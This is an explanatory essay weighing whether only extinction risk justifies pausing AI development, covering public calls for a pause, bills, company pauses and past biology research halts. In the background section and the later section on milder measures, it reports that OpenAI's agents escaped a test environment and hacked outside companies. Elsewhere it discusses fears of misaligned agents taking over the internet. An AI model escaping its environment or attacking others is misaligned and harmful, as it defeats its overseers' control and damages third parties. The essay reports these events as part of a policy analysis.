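# Is the risk of human extinction the only acceptable reason to pause AI development?

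## What has been proposed, and the three reasons given

A pause in AI development stops specified work on AI systems until a stated date or until a stated condition is met. When a law or treaty imposes the pause, people usually call it a moratorium. The work to be paused is mostly the training of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build. Some proposals cover only superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Several of these companies have said that building it is their goal.

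The first widely signed demand for a pause dates from March 2023. The demands grew stronger in the second half of 2026, when companies reported that AI was doing a growing share of the work of building its successors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that in July OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step supervision) had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including the AI firm Hugging Face. Those who want a pause argue that advanced AI could kill everyone, that nobody has authorised its builders to run such risks, and that it could give very few people lasting power. The first may seem like the only reason grave enough to justify stopping a line of research.

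### Four kinds of pause

A single company can pause its own work without anyone else's agreement, as Anthropic was doing in early December 2026. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for the company's next model by at least six weeks, to January, and said he would extend the delay if safety work had not gone far enough by then. The pause is narrow, because smaller-scale research inside the company continues, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) noted. It is also hard to check, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic's own documents are the only evidence for both the original date and the new one. A company that pauses alone also gives its rivals time to catch up or pull ahead. This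 is the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline, in which all the developers might prefer a slower race but each loses by slowing first.

An agreement among companies removes some of that disadvantage. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and all pause when a test finds them. Competition law is an obstacle because rivals who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel.

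A national law binds every developer in the country, including those unwilling to pause. The fullest example is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that under the House version, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system whose training takes 10²⁵ or more computing operations, or deploy an unreleased one, until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set the required safety rules. The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently. The Sanders bill had not left committee by early December, according to Phillips (2026) in *Call Me A Radical*. Another bill, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce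 secretary suspend a single company's development where its actions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains.

An international treaty would bind developers in several countries at once. Common Dreams quotes Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, who called in November 2026 for an immediate stop to the training of new frontier models and a deal with China to extend the stop abroad. Governments are far from doing this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomed the steps the White House had taken towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

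### The three reasons

The extinction argument is that AI development should pause because it could kill all humans. It usually supposes that alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend, fails. A system far more capable than people, with goals of its own, might then remove them as an obstacle. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Common Dreams.

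The legitimacy reason for a pause is that the people exposed to the consequences of AI development have not authorised it. Someone who expects the technology to turn out well could still make this argument, since it is about who decides. Anthony Aguirre is executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has organised two of the main public calls. He said in the announcement of the second, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK" (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

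The power reason for a pause is that AI development could give a few people, firms, states or AI systems lasting power over everyone else. This argument does not depend on superintelligence, because tools for mass surveillance and automated warfare would be enough to raise the concern. Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist whom Common Dreams also quotes, sees no risk that superintelligence is coming and thinks the danger comes from the "technofascists" who control the software.

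Writers on these dangers often speak of existential catastrophe, which means extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe even if billions of people lived under it in good health. So anyone who says that only existential catastrophe could justify a pause already accepts the gravest version of the power reason, and can't also claim that only extinction could justify one.

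"Loss of control" is a vaguer phrase. If people lose control of an AI system, it might kill them all, rule them, or do a great deal of damage and then fail. The extinction reason covers the first outcome and the power reason covers the second, but neither covers the third. Most of the public calls refer to control without specifying the outcome, so sorting them takes some judgement.

### What the public calls asked for, and why

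Only one of the main calls rests on extinction alone, and it did not ask for a pause. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to make it "a global priority" to lower the risk that AI causes human extinction, as it should with dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, quotes the statement and points out that it called for no particular law or action. The Center for AI Safety, in *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, likewise describes it as acknowledging a risk.

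Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) did call for a pause. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The letter does not use the word "extinction". Its case rests on four questions, about propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and losing control of civilisation. The third could be read as including extinction, but the next sentence gives a different reason, legitimacy: "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." That reason applies to the question about jobs as much as to the one about control. The Future of Life Institute counts 31,810 signatures. The Guardian reported six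 months after the letter that it had not produced a halt.

The Future of Life Institute's second call, the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, has gathered more than twice as many signatures as the first. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Because the prohibition could be lifted once those conditions are met, it counts as a pause, although it might stop little at first. As thezvi observed, critics who expect no superintelligence for years should also expect the prohibition to leave ordinary AI development alone in the meantime. The statement's preamble lists concerns including economic obsolescence, disempowerment, lost freedoms and national security, and ends with "even potential human extinction". The statement therefore includes all three reasons, though the legitimacy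 reason appears mainly in the condition of public support.

Signatories of that statement emphasized different parts of it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said it was not a moratorium in the usual sense and defended it by saying that developers themselves see a significant chance of extinction. Aguirre appealed to the public's refusal. Both remarks appear in Hardin's announcement in support of the same sentence.

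Two calls from inside the industry followed in 2026, and neither would halt anything by itself. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by employees of the leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI research, should that become necessary. Its stated worry is that capabilities could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the statement does not ask for a stop or a pause. Some signatories went further in comments collected by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Jason Wolfe of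 OpenAI wanted democratic processes to settle the pace of progress, and his colleague Micah Carroll thought an indefinite ban might soon be urgent.

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow the growth of capabilities without halting training. His first reason was that AI that helps to build better AI could outrun human understanding and control. His second was the Hugging Face attack, which showed him what a more capable group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would be a disaster but far short of extinction. He presented legitimacy as a further benefit of slowing down, arguing that society must have a say in how people use the technology and that slower progress would allow time for public deliberation. Lawmakers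 behind three state AI safety laws had made a similar appeal to the companies that month, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), citing the risk of catastrophe from a rush to build.

Amodei also raises concentration of power in his essays, but as a reason not to stop. He argues that if the democracies do not build advanced AI, authoritarian states will. On 30 November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet in the same essay he proposed a law that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds until safety had improved to match. According to Tech Trenches, he also wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. Phillips reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked the same day for proof of sufficient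 safeguards at successive thresholds. A block that starts at a threshold and lifts when a developer meets a condition is a pause in the ordinary sense.

In early November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, put a pause on advanced AI development at the top of her party's agenda, together with a ban on superintelligence. She repeated the demand on 22 November, citing engineers' warnings about "the catastrophic consequences of inaction". On the same day Sanders gave both the extinction and power reasons, citing Hinton and the danger of AI "becoming independent of human control" and then turning to "the greed of the Big Tech oligarchs". He demanded the pause again in a Senate speech on 2 December. His bill's definitions also combine the two reasons. Associated Press' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that the bill would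 ban systems able to plan and execute the "destruction or disempowerment of humanity". The word "or" extends the ban to systems that could subjugate people without killing them.

| Call | What would stop | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, for at least six months | Loss of control and replacement by nonhuman minds; legitimacy ("unelected tech leaders"); propaganda; jobs |
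| Center for AI Safety sentence, May 2023 | Nothing | Extinction |
| Future of Life Institute statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence, until two conditions hold | Extinction; power (disempowerment, lost freedoms); legitimacy (public support); economic and security risks |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet; asks for the tools to slow automated AI research | Loss of understanding and control |
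| Amodei, September 2026 | Nothing outright; capabilities would grow more slowly | Loss of control; large-scale cyber damage; legitimacy as a further benefit |
| Ansari and Sanders, November 2026 | Advanced AI development, until federal rules exist; superintelligence for good | Extinction and loss of control; power ("Big Tech oligarchs") |

Every call in the table to stop some part of AI development gives more than one reason. *The MisAnthropic Statement* of November 2026 comes closest to objecting only on grounds of power. It accuses Anthropic of a "reckless attempt to amass power" but, like the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction risk, does not ask for a halt.

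The wording is a weak guide to what signatories believe, however, because people draft these texts to win signatures. In his commentary on the July 2026 letter, thezvi says that leaving out the full existential threat was one of the choices that let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risk, and he thinks it was correct. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and among the most pessimistic writers on AI, complained in the same discussion that the letter downplayed the threat. A text that doesn't mention extinction may therefore have many signatories whose main fear is extinction.

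### Necessary and sufficient reasons

The claim that extinction is the only acceptable reason to pause AI development means that a pause is justified only if there is a risk of extinction. Some risks of extinction might still not justify a pause. In the same way, a country might let only citizens vote in national elections but exclude citizens who are children.

One counterexample would refute the claim that extinction risk is the only acceptable reason to pause AI development. If the legitimacy reason or the power reason is sufficient by itself to justify even one modest kind of pause, the claim is false. A critic need not show that extinction is unlikely, or that the other reason would justify every pause anyone has proposed. A defender must show more than that legitimacy and power each fail alone, because the two might justify a pause together, and the public calls also mention unemployment,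 cyberattacks and national security.

The calls for a pause do not themselves prove that anything other than extinction risk can justify one. A defender of the extinction-only view can say that the March 2023 letter's case rested entirely on the fear of losing control and that its line about unelected leaders added nothing, or that the signatories were wrong. The proper test is to assume there is no risk of extinction and ask whether the remaining reasons would still justify the same pause.

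Whether extinction risk is sufficient to justify a pause is a separate question from whether it is necessary. Somebody might think that nothing less could justify a pause and still reject a particular one, because the probability of extinction is too small or because rivals abroad would ignore the pause. Amodei, for example, grants that the risks are grave but rejects a general pause, though he says that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that anyone could build AI safely. Extinction risk might also be sufficient without being necessary, in which case it would be an acceptable reason to pause but not the only one. The answer may also depend on the kind of pause. A reason strong enough for a six-week delay at one company may be far too weak for a statute with prison terms of up to twenty years.

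## The case for accepting only extinction, and the standard a reason must meet

### Three versions of the claim

People who say that only extinction could justify a pause may mean three things. On the strict version, only a risk that all humans die is enough. On the wide version, only a risk of existential catastrophe is enough, which includes both extinction and permanent losses that leave people alive. The comparative version doesn't limit which kinds of harm count, but says the losses from delaying advanced AI are so great that only a harm as large as extinction could outweigh them.

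The strict version has consequences that few people would accept. An AI-designed disease that killed all but a few thousand people would not amount to extinction, so the risk of it could not justify even a short pause, and neither could a risk of permanent enslavement. A defender might reply that any disaster on that scale also carries some risk of extinction, and so qualifies. That is probably true of the disease, but it is much less plausible for enslavement, because a regime that lives off its subjects has reason to keep them alive.

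The wide version avoids this result by accepting unending tyranny as a reason to pause, which admits part of the power reason. It still excludes the legitimacy reason entirely, as well as a regime that lasts eighty years and then falls, or a company that dominates only one country. Its defender has to explain why tyranny should count only if it is permanent, when most people born under the eighty-year regime would never have known anything else.

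Published estimates of the danger often use the wide version. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that asked the audience at a Harvard event for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". An essay in New Humanist cites a 2023 survey of AI experts that also combined the two outcomes, and gives the median answer as 5 per cent. That figure doesn't separate extinction from disempowerment, so a defender of the strict version can't use it as an estimate of extinction risk alone.

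The comparative version can be written as a small calculation. Let H be the size of a harm, Δp the amount by which a pause lowers its probability, and C the cost of the pause. The pause is worth having if Δp × H is greater than C, and under the comparative version only extinction makes H large enough. But C varies a great deal from one pause to another. Suppose a pause would cut the probability of a $500 billion cyberattack, which is within the range Amodei fears, by two percentage points. The pause would then be worth up to $10 billion for that reason alone. A ten-year worldwide halt would surely cost far more, while a six-week delay to one model might cost less. The numbers are invented, and a shorter pause may also lower the probability by less. Still, the comparative version depends on costs that someone has to check for each pause, so it cannot rule out a reason in advance.

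### Who defends it

No one seems to have defended the strict version outright in print, so the case for it has to be assembled from related arguments. Matthew Barnett's *The standard case for delaying AI* comes closest to defending the comparative version. It was written for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Barnett argues that, for people alive today, delay makes sense if they are very confident that AI will cause extinction ("such as above 50%") or are unusually averse to risk. He thinks people who put the risk below about 15 per cent should prefer to speed up, because advanced AI might cure ageing in time to help them.

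Barnett only partly supports the strict version, though. He counts it as an existential catastrophe if the human species survives but is "radically disempowered", and he grants that one could coherently argue for delay on the ground that misaligned AI would cause immense suffering. He also sets a high standard in order to oppose most pauses, and he doesn't discuss whether a lack of authorisation could meet it.

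Supporters of a pause do not usually confine themselves to extinction either. *We're not ready*, a discussion of pausing posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a global halt that would end once developers could see how to go further with "negligible catastrophic risk", and a catastrophe need not kill everyone. Nate Soares comes closer to an extinction-only position when he urges campaigners to put extinction first, but that is advice about what to say, and someone could follow it while believing that other reasons are good too.

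### The benefits that delay would forgo

The most serious argument for the comparative version starts from the harm a pause would do. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, suppose that superintelligence could speed up medicine so much that ageing would no longer limit the human lifespan. They observe that people who care a great deal about their own or their families' survival may judge a path to superintelligence by whether it is fast enough to save them. If superintelligence could extend lives in this way, a long delay would let people die who could have been saved, and it may seem that only a threat to a similar number of lives could justify it.

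This argument is strongest against long, general pauses. A delay of a few weeks at one company, while its rivals carry on, would barely postpone a cure for ageing, if at all. Even for long pauses, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premise, and Bostrom and colleagues don't draw it. They treat both the benefits and the danger of extinction as matters of efficiency, meaning the total good available. They say a policy should also be judged by how the benefits are shared, which beings come to exist, and how people make the decisions.

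Sharing matters because a cure for ageing helps only the people who can get it. A small group with lasting power over everyone else could withhold the cure or sell it on terms that few could meet. Anyone who opposes a pause for the sake of these benefits should therefore also worry about concentrated power.

### Harms that ordinary law could repair

Extinction leaves nobody to correct the mistake, but people, courts and legislatures survive most other harms and can respond to them. A government can tax a monopoly or break it up, compensate workers who lose their jobs, and fine a company whose system discriminates. A defender may therefore argue that only the risk of extinction justifies stopping a whole line of research, because lesser tools would deal with every other harm.

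Many voters seem to share the preference for lesser tools. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely US voters, who preferred mandatory safety standards to an outright ban on more powerful systems by 66 per cent to 21. Support for a pause can look much higher when the question is different. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* found that 64 per cent of US adults wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI, but 73 per cent in the same survey favoured slow, heavily regulated development, so many respondents must have endorsed both. Both surveys show that people like standards, but neither can establish that standards would work.

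The argument also relies on too sharp a contrast between standards and pauses. Suppose a law requires a system to pass a safety test before its developer trains a larger one, and the system fails. The developer must then stop, so the standard has produced a pause. If failing had no consequences, the compulsory test would have little force. A commenter in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, a forum discussion about the campaign group of that name, goes further and says that registries, compulsory testing and security rules don't matter without at least a conditional pause when systems cross agreed danger lines. That is too strong, since good security can stop thieves from stealing a model whether or not anyone halts its training.

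A more basic difficulty is that ordinary law depends on working institutions. Courts can restrain a company only as long as the company can't ignore them. If AI let a government watch every opponent and enforce its orders without soldiers who might refuse, people would lose the usual remedies for bad government just when they needed them. The defender is right that reversible harms call for milder measures, but some harms short of extinction are irreversible too. For example, nobody can recall a dangerous model once its developer has published it and thousands of people have copied it.

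### The danger of a licence to halt research

A state that may stop a technology on vague grounds, such as public unease or unfairness, will sooner or later stop one for bad reasons. Officials might use the power to protect a favoured firm or silence a critic. On this argument, accepting only extinction risk as a reason to pause AI is like allowing a government to declare an emergency only in wartime. The rule may forbid some useful measures, but its clarity makes the power harder to abuse.

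Another participant in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* warns that a broad coalition against AI could restrict systems that have little to do with existential risk, such as image generators, or could strengthen the largest companies by driving out independent researchers. An artist who fears for her income and a researcher who fears extinction can both sign a petition for a pause but want different systems stopped.

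The worry about abuse, however, counts at least as much against accepting extinction as a reason to pause. The essay in New Humanist warns that "fear can harden law into tyranny", and it is discussing the fear that superintelligence will kill us all. Someone who believes everyone may die has little patience for hearings and appeals. An official who wanted emergency powers would find extinction a far more useful pretext than unfairness, partly because nobody can easily prove that the danger has passed.

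The essay's remedy is to require that any law on AI, whatever the reason for it, be open to public debate and legal challenge, narrow in scope, and reversible. It approves of much in the European Union's AI Act, which elected representatives passed and which concentrates on high-risk uses, but it faults the Act for having no date on which it lapses unless legislators renew it. A pause with an end date, a right of appeal and a precise list of covered systems would be hard to abuse even if its purpose were to protect democracy, and harder to abuse than an open-ended ban justified by extinction.

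### Whether the focus on extinction serves the powerful

Companies can exploit the fear of extinction too. The philosopher Seth Lazar, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made this point, among other criticisms, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, their May 2023 response to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. They argued that the greatest risks from technology have come from the people who control it and use it to gain power and wealth. Several of the statement's signatories ran leading AI companies and were well placed to do the same. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan thought the regulations these executives proposed against future rogue systems would entrench the executives' position, and warned against people who want to "profit from bringing the people fire, and be trusted as the firefighters".

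The three also took the statement's reference to risks "from AI" to suggest a machine acting by itself. They said that a reckless or malicious person with AI's help could probably do anything a rogue machine might one day do, and do it sooner. They also argued that if the signatories really believed that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, those who ran companies should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to national governments. Since those signatories had not done so, the three inferred that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would take a scientific advance that nobody could predict. They concluded that inequality and the loss of freedom should come first, and that people should ask whether there was anywhere "a democratic majority for creating such systems at all".

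The inference about timing was reasonable in 2023, but it is weaker now that developers report that AI does a growing share of the work on its own successors. The objection about interests has held up better, though it applies to some pauses and not to others. A licensing scheme that only rich companies can afford would help those companies. A pause on training the most capable models would restrict them first, although it could also preserve their lead if it let them keep selling their existing models while newcomers could not catch up.

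Extinction might be a real danger even if companies benefit from talking about it. But Lazar and colleagues do show how much regulators would miss if extinction were all they could consider. They would have no grounds for asking whether a safety measure had given more power to the people it was supposed to restrain.

### A reason that everyone shares

Some political philosophers hold that a law should rest on reasons that people with different moral outlooks can all accept. Survival looks like the best candidate, because nearly all citizens want to live, even though they disagree about equality, religion and the proper size of government. Complaints about oligarchs or unelected experts appeal more to some parties than to others.

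In *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, Soares argues that even an uncompromising believer in free markets should object to developers who gamble with other people's lives and pay nothing for it. By libertarian principles, the developers should immediately pay every citizen they endanger, since the dead can't collect damages. He calls this apocalypse insurance.

The argument shows that people with very different politics can object to the same risk. But the libertarian objects that the developers have taken a chance with something that belongs to other people, without buying the right to do so. That objection is close to the legitimacy reason, and it would apply just as well to a danger that could ruin everyone without killing anyone. Soares himself speaks of risks to people's lives and livelihoods.

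People who agree that human survival matters can also disagree about how much delay it justifies. Barnett thinks that the death of everyone now alive would be a moral disaster. But he rejects the idea that the survival of the human species is overwhelmingly important in itself, because AI systems might carry on civilisation and their lives might matter as much as ours. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* makes the same argument and calls such a replacement an absolute disaster for eight billion people but not an astronomical one. Readers who care about future human generations will disagree, and so will accept a longer pause.

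The wish not to live under someone else's unchecked power is also widespread. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that in a test of campaign messages, conservatives worried more than liberals that China or other countries would gain control of chips and use them against the United States. American liberals who distrust technology billionaires have a similar fear, though of a different ruler.

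### Which message persuades

Some campaigners would cite only extinction because one plain message may persuade better than a list of reasons. Even if this is true, it does not show that the other reasons are bad. But the claim matters to anyone who has to win support for a pause, and there is some evidence about it.

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), Soares argues for speaking plainly. He thinks listeners become suspicious when the remedy looks too small for the danger. His example is SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. After the veto, one drafter concluded that a milder bill might have passed, while Soares concluded from remarks by Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance that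 politicians had mistaken the bill for ordinary regulation of a growing industry. He admits that the episode fits both views.

Soares's better evidence is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement, and five praised the book strongly. Most of the elected officials and people working in AI they asked declined to comment. These are anecdotes about a selected group of readers, as Soares partly acknowledges, and they can't show what would persuade a wider public.

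The largest relevant message test, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), points the other way. It asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent saw four messages at a time, chose the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. On average, messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk scored lowest. The abstract slightly overstates this result by calling existential risk the weakest theme in every demographic group, since it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

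The method ranks messages against each other. It doesn't measure whether any of them changed people's minds, and a message that ranks last may still persuade some people. Trippenbach and colleagues, several of whom work for campaigning organisations, did not ask about support for a pause. They tested no message about authorisation, and inequality, the theme closest to the power reason, was also among the weaker ones. Their results therefore don't support choosing power over extinction as a slogan. They suggest that campaigners who want to attract many people should talk about jobs. Engagious likewise found that the line "AI is dehumanizing", which belongs to none of the three main reasons for a pause, scored much better than the argument it replaced.

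Another objection to talking about extinction is that it distracts from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, all in the United States except 1,500 in Britain. They randomly assigned people to read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms and, in the later experiments, how likely and serious those harms were.

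Reading about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, those who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correcting for multiple tests. The third experiment had a larger sample and found no such drop. Participants in every condition of that experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

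These findings weaken the charge that extinction crowds out everything else, at least among people who have just read five headlines. They provide little evidence about newspapers, parliaments or research budgets, where attention and money may be scarcer. They also leave the campaigners' question open, because Hoes and Gilardi never showed one group both kinds of headline. Neither experiment ran a direct test, which would give some people the extinction reason, others the power or legitimacy reason and others all three, and then ask everyone about the same pause.

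Persuading people that AI will cause human extinction could lead some of them to violence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* observes that a radicalised young man who believes superintelligence will kill everyone might see burning down a chief executive's house as the lesser evil. The same logic could tempt somebody who expects permanent tyranny, though warnings of tyranny have been used less to frighten people.

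### Five questions to ask of any reason

The arguments for accepting only extinction fail as arguments for excluding everything else, but most of them identify something that a good reason for a pause should establish. Delay can be expensive. Reversible harms don't call for drastic remedies, and a state should not be able to halt research on a vague suspicion. These demands apply to any reason, including extinction, and they lead to five questions:

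1. How serious is the harm?
2. How good is the evidence for it?
3. Can it be undone?
4. Would a milder measure do?
5. Would a pause reduce it?

The seriousness of a harm depends on how many people it affects, how badly, and for how long. Any assessment of seriousness should also include the wrong of exposing people to grave danger without their agreement, even if the danger never materialises. Otherwise the legitimacy reason would fail the standard by definition.

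As a reason to pause, extinction is very strong on seriousness but much weaker on evidence. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that forecasts more than about five years ahead are almost useless for policy, and asks whether governments should halt progress over risks that nobody can quantify. It adds that humans have never gone extinct, so the base rate is zero. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because any species able to calculate its own extinction rate must have survived so far.

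*Big bang, low bar* replies to a *Nature* editorial that had dismissed talk of an AI doomsday. Its title suggests the principle that the larger a possible harm is, the less evidence we need before taking it seriously. That is sensible, but taking a danger seriously might mean only testing for it or paying for research. A long ban needs stronger evidence, and the more a proposed pause would sacrifice, the stronger the evidence should be.

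Whether a harm can be undone depends on who would be left to undo it, how long they would take, and what people would lose in the meantime. The same question applies to the pause. A halt that ends automatically is easier to justify than one that continues until a hostile legislature repeals it, because a mistake about the danger would do less harm.

A measure milder than a pause still has to work against the particular harm. If the worry is that a company will release an unsafe model, banning its release may be enough, and training can continue. But the ban would come too late if the model could escape or do damage before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

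Finally, a pause reduces a harm only if something changes while it lasts. Six months without new training runs won't make AI safer unless researchers use the time to make progress on alignment or governments use it to build the means of enforcement. Waiting also doesn't make a decision legitimate if nobody consults the public. And if rivals abroad continue, the pause may only change who builds the dangerous system.

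Two of the five questions can each rule out a reason on their own. A reason fails if a milder measure would work as well, or if the pause would not reduce the harm. The other three, seriousness, evidence and irreversibility, can partly make up for each other, so a very grave and irreversible harm may justify a short pause even if the evidence is fairly weak. No formula determines how much one can offset another, and people who apply the questions honestly will sometimes disagree.

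### Stopping one's own work and stopping other people's

A company that halts its own AI work needs less justification than a government that bans the work for everyone. The company is free to stop, and although it may have to answer to its investors and to customers with contracts, it forces nobody else to stop. Those who think it mistaken can go on building AI, and the company can resume right away if the worry proves groundless. Society loses little of AI's potential benefit as long as competent rivals continue.

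A ban takes that choice away from people who may disagree with the reason for it, possibly under threat of prison. It also delays the benefits for everyone, even people who would gladly have accepted the risk. A government should therefore have better evidence than a company needs to halt its own work, show that milder measures would fail, and give those affected a way to challenge the decision. An agreement among companies falls in between, because each company joins voluntarily but together they may leave their customers with no other supplier.

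The view that only extinction can justify a pause is harder to defend when a developer halts its own work than when someone bans the work of others. If Anthropic delays a model for six weeks because its safety work isn't finished, it would be odd to call the delay unjustified unless that work bears on human extinction. A risk of serious cyberattacks would surely be reason enough, and doubts about whether the public wants the model at all might be too. A defender of the extinction-only view therefore has to limit it to pauses imposed on others.

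## Reasons accepted for pauses in other fields and at AI companies

The people who called for several well-known research halts in biology and climate science gave reasons other than the risk of extinction. If only that risk could justify stopping other people's research, those halts were mistakes. AI companies have also halted parts of their own work. These cases show which reasons scientists, governments and companies have accepted, and how large a halt each reason supported.

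### Fear of accidents

In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* in *Science*. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Most of this work used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, so altered strains might spread among people. The group admitted that the danger was only potential and that there was little experimental evidence about it.

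The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could go ahead if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The group thought a few of the most dangerous experiments should still wait.

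Accidents also led the US to pause funding for gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus or bacterium so that it gains an ability, such as spreading more easily. On 17 October 2014 the White House and the Department of Health and Human Services, citing recent safety failures at federal laboratories, announced that the government would give no new funding to projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. They also asked researchers who already had grants for such projects to stop voluntarily. The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the department adopted a procedure for reviewing such experiments before funding them. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the government had a new policy.

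An escaped influenza virus might kill millions of people but would be very unlikely to kill everyone, and the officials who announced the 2014 pause did not claim it would. Berg's group did not appeal to extinction either. In both cases, people accepted a limited halt on uncertain evidence because the harm could spread far beyond the laboratory, and they used the time to work out safer ways to proceed.

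### Halts that waited for public approval

The scientists at Asilomar discussed only safety. Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, soon asked who was entitled to accept the risk, after Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA work. In July 1976 the city council called for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, which it later extended, and appointed a board of local people from outside the field to study them. In January 1977 the board recommended that the research go ahead with some precautions beyond the federal rules, and the council passed an ordinance the next month. The board held that the pursuit of knowledge could not justify exposing the public to risk unless informed citizens were willing to accept it. This is very close to the legitimacy reason for pausing AI, although many residents were also afraid of infection.

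The closing statement of the International Summit on Human Gene Editing, held in Washington in December 2015, addressed heritable editing, which changes eggs, sperm or embryos so that any children inherit the change. It called using the technique in patients irresponsible until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was broad societal consensus about the proposed use. Because both conditions had to hold, proof of safety alone would not have ended the pause. Laboratory research was free to continue. The statement also raised the concern that permanent genetic enhancements for part of the population could deepen inequality or be used to coerce people, which resembles the power reason.

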